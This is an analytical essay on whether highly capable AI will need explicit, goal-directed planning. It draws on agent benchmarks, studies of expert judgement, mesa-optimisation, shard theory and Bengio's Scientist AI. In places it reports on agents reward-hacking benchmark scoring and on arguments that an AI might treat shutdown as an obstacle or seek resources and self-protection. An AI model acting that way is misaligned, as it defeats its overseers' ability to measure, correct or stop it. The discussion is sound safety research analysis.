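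Experiments that keep the model fixed give more direct evidence about what reasoning adds, and their results differ. In *SteP* (2023), a web agent did at least as well with written reasoning as without it on each of 45 tasks. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning made an agent perform worse. In one, the agent attempted a calculation without a tool and got it wrong, but when run without reasoning it correctly used a code tool. In another, it concluded that it could not access an online document and never tried to open it. These are selected examples, so they show how reasoning can go wrong but not how often.

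*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its cycle of actions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised coding scaffolds apparently did not give Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 longer time horizons than METR's own simpler defaults did.

None of these experiments isolates planning. Turning off written reasoning also removes calculation and checking, and changing the scaffold leaves the model free to plan as before. A cleaner test would keep the amount of writing the same and vary only whether the agent had to predict the results of its actions, much as the decision controls did for fire commanders.

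Success on long benchmark tasks also carries over only partly to ordinary work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

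Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, these forecasts imply time horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap matters, but its size depends heavily on the 80% standard. If 15% of real tasks fail for reasons no agent could overcome, such as missing permissions, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

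METR gives reasons to expect a gap between agents' performance on its tasks and on real work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

### Why it helps to be able to check the answer

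The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

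Reasoning produces more candidate answers, and this is most useful when the model can tell which of them are right. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success. With ten independent attempts and a perfect check, the chance of finding a right answer is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Without any check, choosing one of the ten answers at random still succeeds only 20% of the time. An imperfect check helps, but less than a perfect one. If it accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%, chance of being right, and more attempts don't raise this. If it accepts half of the wrong answers instead, the chance is 33%.

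A model that can't recognise a flawed step in a plan may build on it. *Free Energy Heuristics* cites experiments by Stechly and colleagues in which extra reasoning made models worse at planning tasks when they had no way to verify their plans.

Checks matter during training as well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers. This is easier when a program can mark the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where programs can do the marking, and warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. Two things could explain this pattern. Models have had more training in reasoning in these fields, and they can also test their answers as they work.

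An automatic check is useful only if passing it requires doing the task. METR's staff review suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring. Someone choosing a research direction, by contrast, may have no test to run, and it can take months of work to find out whether the choice was good.

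## Whether highly capable AI will need goal-directed planning

People usually plan when they choose a research direction, and it is tempting to conclude that a highly capable AI would have to do the same. Going from what helps human experts to what AI will need takes six premises:

1. Under some conditions, skilled people do better when they plan explicitly than when they act on trained intuition alone.
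2. The cause lies in the tasks, not in limits that only people have.
3. Highly capable AI will work on tasks of this kind.
4. Training can't supply good enough answers in advance.
5. The AI itself has to do the planning, because people or surrounding software can't do it instead.
6. The AI keeps the aim it plans for from one task to the next.

If the first four premises are true, hard cases require planning, but a person with an AI adviser could do that planning. The premise about lasting aims matters most for safety, because a system that keeps an aim has a reason to protect its ability to pursue it.

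The experiments on time limits in chess and on doctors who tested a first diagnosis support the first premise, but the evidence on fire commanders is weaker. The third premise is nearly true by definition, since few people would call an AI highly capable if it failed whenever a problem was new or long.

In this section, AI "needs" planning if the alternatives require so many more resources that highly capable systems will in effect have to plan. Planning isn't logically necessary, since a system could act perfectly by looking up the right action for every possible situation in a table. But nobody could build such a table for chess, let alone for running a company.

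### How an AI's limits differ from a person's

People plan slowly, and their intuition has gaps because they learn from only one lifetime of examples. AI can search faster, so planning takes less time, but it can also train on far more examples, which reduces the benefit of planning.

In the earlier choice between A and B, thinking was worth 2. A person for whom the effort of thinking is a loss of 3 should act at once, and a machine for which it is a loss of 0.01 should think. But if training had already taught the machine so much about B that more thought would add only 0.005, the machine should also act at once. Faster hardware and more data therefore don't settle whether AI will plan more or less than people.

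An AI can also run in many copies at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists copying and fast communication among the advantages that could make AI superhuman. A person who makes one decision a week needs 15 years to see 780 outcomes. A thousand copies deciding at the same rate could collect that many within a week, as long as the outcomes were independent and arrived quickly. If each outcome took ten years to arrive, running more copies would not shorten the wait.

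| Condition | Why planning can help people | Whether the cause carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Stored answers don't fit the case, but a correct model of it can produce new ones | Yes, though broader training leaves fewer cases that are new |
| Opponents | They look for situations that habit handles badly | Yes, and perhaps more strongly, because copies share weaknesses and attackers can practise on one of them |
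| Noise | People see too few outcomes to learn what works, and planning can provide tests and fallbacks | Partly: copies can pool outcomes, but some outcomes stay unpredictable and spoil long plans |
| Long chains of steps | There are too many possible sequences to learn an answer to each | Yes, though a system that can check its progress may need to look only a few steps ahead |

When a task is novel, involves opponents or requires a long chain of steps, planning helps mostly because of the task itself. Noisy tasks are the weakest evidence that highly capable AI will need planning, since simple formulas often work better than planning on them, even for people.

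Training can cover many of these cases in advance, but the game programs suggest it won't cover all of them. The best chess networks still play better with search, and KataGo's training left it vulnerable to the ring attack. Search didn't fully protect KataGo either, so planning can fail for some of the same reasons as trained intuition.

### Searching, having an aim and keeping it

People who disagree about whether AI will plan often have different claims in mind. The weakest is that a system searches, generating candidates and picking one that scores well. A stronger claim is that it does goal-directed planning, searching for actions that serve an aim it represents. The strongest is that this aim persists across tasks.

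Suppose someone asks a route planner for the quickest way to a hospital. The program compares many combinations of roads, estimates the arrival time for each and returns the fastest. Reaching the hospital is its goal only for that request. If the driver later asks for a route to the airport, nothing in the program still favours the hospital, so it won't give false directions to bring the driver back there. The same would be true of a much better route planner with live traffic data for a whole continent.

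A theorem prover is a program that searches for a chain of logical steps from accepted statements to the one it has to prove. It may examine millions of steps, but none of them is an action in the world, so it can search without predicting any real event. It has no aim that lasts beyond the task, and when it finishes, it can start on an unrelated theorem.

These examples don't show that a more general system would be equally harmless. The route planner's designers kept the search separate from the destination, so a user can change the destination by typing an address. A network that learns to search may also learn what to search for, in which case nobody could change its goal just by typing in a new one.

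*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates this with an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent could learn to seek doors or to seek anything red, and either would earn full reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture. Its aim would persist because the network had learned it in training rather than receiving it in a request.

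Whether an aim lasts therefore depends partly on where the system stores it. People can keep an aim between tasks, as a fire commander does in caring about saving lives at every incident. But none of the experiments on experts varied whether people kept one, so they can't show whether doing so makes people more capable.

### Arguments that hard problems require planning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, argue that an AI able to do impressive enough things will tend to "want" things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that "wanting" here means reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes and adapting to obstacles, whether or not the AI feels anything.

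*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, starts with a thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater indefinitely, because it has no expectation that could turn out wrong. It then turns to a wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. The wasp left a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket a few inches, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, up to forty times. In another colony, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

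Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who memorises turns with one who learns a street map and can plot a route between any two points. They argue that a system that models the world and searches for plans copes with new problems much faster than one that relies on memorised responses. They also think the benefit comes gradually, since natural selection wouldn't have maintained mice's larger brains, which use more energy, if being a little more flexible than a spider had been useless to them.

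The human evidence supports this part of the argument, since the courier who crossed one closed bridge off a map had the same advantage as the driver with the street map. But some increases in flexibility may not come from planning. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the quicker wasp may have followed a higher-level rule about skipping steps when a routine fails. A thermostat also shows a very simple form of what they call wanting, although it predicts nothing. An AI could therefore "want" things in their sense without planning explicitly.

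Soares applies the argument to long tasks in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Something unexpected nearly always goes wrong in a long project, so a system has to keep returning to the same target to succeed. A system that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one.

Making one complete plan at the start isn't a realistic alternative, because if each of 20 steps could turn out in three ways, it would have to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of events. Something has to observe what has happened and choose again, as the commander at the basement fire did when he saw smoke coming from the eaves.

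This is a good argument for an aim that lasts as long as the task, but it doesn't show that the aim lasts any longer. The aim of a six-month project can be a written instruction that a language model reads before every step, and a different instruction would direct the same model toward a different aim. Even during the project, the model might only be producing a good answer to each request, while the software that sends the requests keeps the work directed at the aim.

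Soares also expects an AI's aims to differ from the ones its developers intended, much as people came to want good meals and admiring friends rather than just as many descendants as possible. An AI good at removing obstacles might then treat an attempt to shut it down as another one. The essay offers less argument for this than for the link between long tasks and persistence. A review posted below it describes some ways to avoid the outcome. An AI might also aim to act with integrity and give that more weight than its other aims. Developers might shape its persistence so that it doesn't extend to acting against people, or keep people involved in long tasks instead of building systems that finish them alone.

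Kumar and Kokotajlo (2021) argue in *P₂B* that another reason to expect planners to do well is that planning can correct itself. A planner with a poor model of the world can plan to improve the model. For example, someone walking through a building while reading a phone glances up to find the door handle so that they can make a better next decision. Kumar and Kokotajlo argue that most good plans include steps like this, and that acquiring resources or protecting oneself can also improve later planning. If so, planners should tend to pull ahead of systems with fixed habits, but their tendency to take such steps could also make them dangerous.

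Kumar and Kokotajlo define planning broadly enough to include a collection of heuristics that behaves like a planner, which makes it almost trivially true that capable agents plan. Whether such agents must represent and compare possible futures remains open. On this narrower question, they say in a footnote that replacing calculation with heuristics tends to shrink the range of environments in which a system still acts like a planner. KataGo's failures fit that view. But self-correction also requires some sign that the model is wrong, and experts in noisy fields can go decades without a clear one.

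### Whether training would favour search

Even if planning is useful, training has to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching for a shape that keeps water in. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call this mesa-optimisation, also commonly known as learned optimisation.

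They use a simple model to explain when training might favour it. Training has a total amount of effort, P, to spend on N kinds of situation that each need a different response. It can spend the effort on tuning those responses directly, or use an amount f(x) to build a system that contributes x units of search whenever it has to act. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The tuning has to be spread across all the situations, while the search can go entirely into the current one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 10,000 and building x units of search takes x² units of resources.

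| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search | Total per situation without search | Total with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Search hardly matters in the model when there are ten kinds of situation, but when there are a thousand, it is best to devote all training to learning to search. This result depends on every situation needing a completely different response. If the thousand situations fell into ten families that each shared a response, search would add almost nothing, as in the ten-situation case. Experts' intuition often carries over between similar cases, so the model probably overstates the advantage of search. It also leaves out the time and effort that search takes at the moment of acting.

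Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a general method can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. For example, a method for solving any maze takes fewer instructions than a list of every turn through a long one. Training on a single maze could therefore produce a system that can solve any maze.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) replies that short programs can be very slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it happens to be in order, which takes an average of about 3.6 million shuffles for ten different numbers. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so any it uses for search is unavailable for improving direct responses. The essay therefore predicts that training will produce mostly heuristics, except in domains such as random mazes, which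 offer few shortcuts.

In the discussion below the essay, the researcher John Wentworth objects that search doesn't have to list every possibility. He argues that people solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into parts and using analogies, and that a network could learn similarly general methods. The essay's author replies that a method that examines only a few dozen options isn't "very search-like". Much of this disagreement is about what "search" means. Someone who breaks a problem into parts and works out what each part would lead to is planning explicitly, even if they consider only a few options.

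Later experiments on networks support part of each view. The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone, in the kind of domain where the essay allowed for search. The evidence for planning in the chess network is weaker. Written reasoning also weakens the essay's main argument, because it lets a language model compute beyond a single pass. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that the ability to save and recall results would make learned search more likely.

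Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, gives another reason to doubt that training produces a system with one overall aim. It holds that rewards build up many heuristics, or shards, each active in certain contexts. The agent in the red-door mazes might learn one tendency to approach doors and another to approach red things, and which was stronger would depend on what it could see. Wentworth thinks this unlikely because many separate tendencies take longer to describe than a search with a simple objective. The 2022 essay argues that training doesn't strongly favour short descriptions. If that is right, Wentworth's objection is much weaker.

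Human experts fit shard theory somewhat, since a fire commander's goals and actions depend on the type of fire. Commanders also simulate an action when the situation calls for it, so a collection of context-dependent responses can include stopping to plan. Shard theory therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI will have a single lasting aim than to doubt that it will plan. A system without search could still pursue something persistently, as a much more elaborate thermostat would. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

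### Capable systems without aims of their own

Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that general capability doesn't have to come from a single general agent. Many AI services could each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or testing code, and together they could do whatever a general system could. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this might make learned search less likely, because each service would meet a narrower range of situations, as in the first row of the table above.

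The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that AI limited to giving answers will be less effective and less intelligent than AI that acts, so people who use agents will outcompete people who don't. This is a prediction about what people will choose to build, and it could be right even if services could do all the work. Drexler's proposal also still requires planning, because in an unfamiliar project someone or something has to divide the work into tasks, notice when the division was wrong and start again. A person, a piece of software or another AI service could do this, but that service's task would then be planning.

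In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues describe dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and preferences about what happens in it. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have no such preferences and could answer only with probabilities.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* how training might achieve this. The training data would distinguish facts from records of what people said. The system would learn from "the Sun revolves around the Earth" only that someone had made the claim, and would have to estimate separately whether it was true. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A system that predicted a bank's collapse would get no credit if the prediction came true by causing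 a panic.

The predictor would still have to understand planning, because it would forecast what people and other AI systems do. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that a system able to reason about how people pursue aims might reuse the same machinery to pursue its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful aim would require many coordinated errors, and that training would have no reason to favour those errors over others. They express this as a limit:

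chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among any group with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small but doesn't measure them.

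*AI Safety* (2026) also answers the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments, use tools and adapt as it goes. Software around the predictor, which the paper calls a scaffold, could do these things under rules that people can inspect. In one example, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system checks them against safety limits before allowing the patch.

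The comparison could use log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system does nothing and 3% if it installs the patch. The log odds rise from −4.60 to −3.48, an increase of 1.12. If the limit on the increase were 1, the system would refuse to install the patch.

If the design works, it will show that a capable system doesn't need aims inside its trained network, but not that the system as a whole can do without goal-directed planning. The scaffold proposes an action for some purpose, the predictor works out the consequences, and the system uses both to decide, which is explicit planning divided between two parts. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what would achieve a goal, carrying out its answers and telling it what happened.

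The division also has a drawback. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI* that if two theories fit the evidence equally well, their system will average over both and have no drive to find out which is right. Kumar and Kokotajlo's planner would look for the missing information, as the start-up founders did when they tested their ideas on customers. A predictor could estimate which experiment would be most informative, but a person or a scaffold would have to supply the goal and run the experiment.

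Bengio has since argued, in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, that new research had extended the design so that the same predictor could become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the extended design would be as technically sound in practice as in theory, or that it would arrive in time to matter. The 2026 safety paper covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to other work.

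### Planning from software, people or training

The premise that the AI itself must plan is therefore the easiest to avoid, at least for a while. In KataGo, for example, ordinary software runs the search. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, its engineers wanted scientific fame, while the program searched for good chess moves. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue did not want its engineers to be famous.

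People can also do the planning and give an AI one short task at a time. In a six-month project, a supervisor might approve each hour's work if it seemed likely to help the project. The AI would then learn to produce work the supervisor approved of, which is a more immediate and narrower aim than the project's success. But if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, checking each one for a minute would take a person nearly 17 hours. The supervisor could check only the important actions, but would first have to identify them. As tasks get longer and the work gets harder to judge, people become more tempted to hand more of the planning to the AI.

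Training does a kind of planning in advance. Hubinger and colleagues compare trained systems to plants, which respond in simple ways that evolution selected, without working out what to do. Planning in advance is enough when the future resembles the past, but in a new situation, a response fixed by training can't change without more training.

### What the human evidence predicts

The experiments on experts support predictions about particular conditions better than a single answer for all capable AI. On familiar tasks with clear feedback, trained responses should account for most of an AI's performance, and turning off planning should reduce it only slightly. Extra deliberation might even make performance worse, as it did for golfers who thought about their swing.

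When one new fact affects many choices, a system that plans from a correct model should make far fewer mistakes as it adapts than one that relies on stored responses. Researchers could test this by telling an agent that a tool it uses often has changed. A planner should adjust every choice that depends on the tool, including ones it hasn't yet seen fail, while a system that relies on stored responses should correct them one at a time.

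If opponents can practise against a fixed copy of an AI, the AI will probably need to learn between contests as well as search when it acts, because search alone is likely to leave weaknesses.

Noise should limit how far ahead planning is useful, even for a system with almost unlimited computation. A more capable AI in business or politics may stand out less for its long plans than for running small trials, keeping fallbacks ready and avoiding bets it couldn't recover from losing.

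Whether a long task requires planning should depend less on its length than on whether mistakes show up in time to correct them. An agent debugging a program needs little look-ahead if it quickly sees that a repair has failed. In Sokoban, however, a careless push may go unnoticed for many moves. An AI that doesn't look ahead in such tasks would have to learn from training which early steps lead to trouble, and this would be harder the more the tasks varied.
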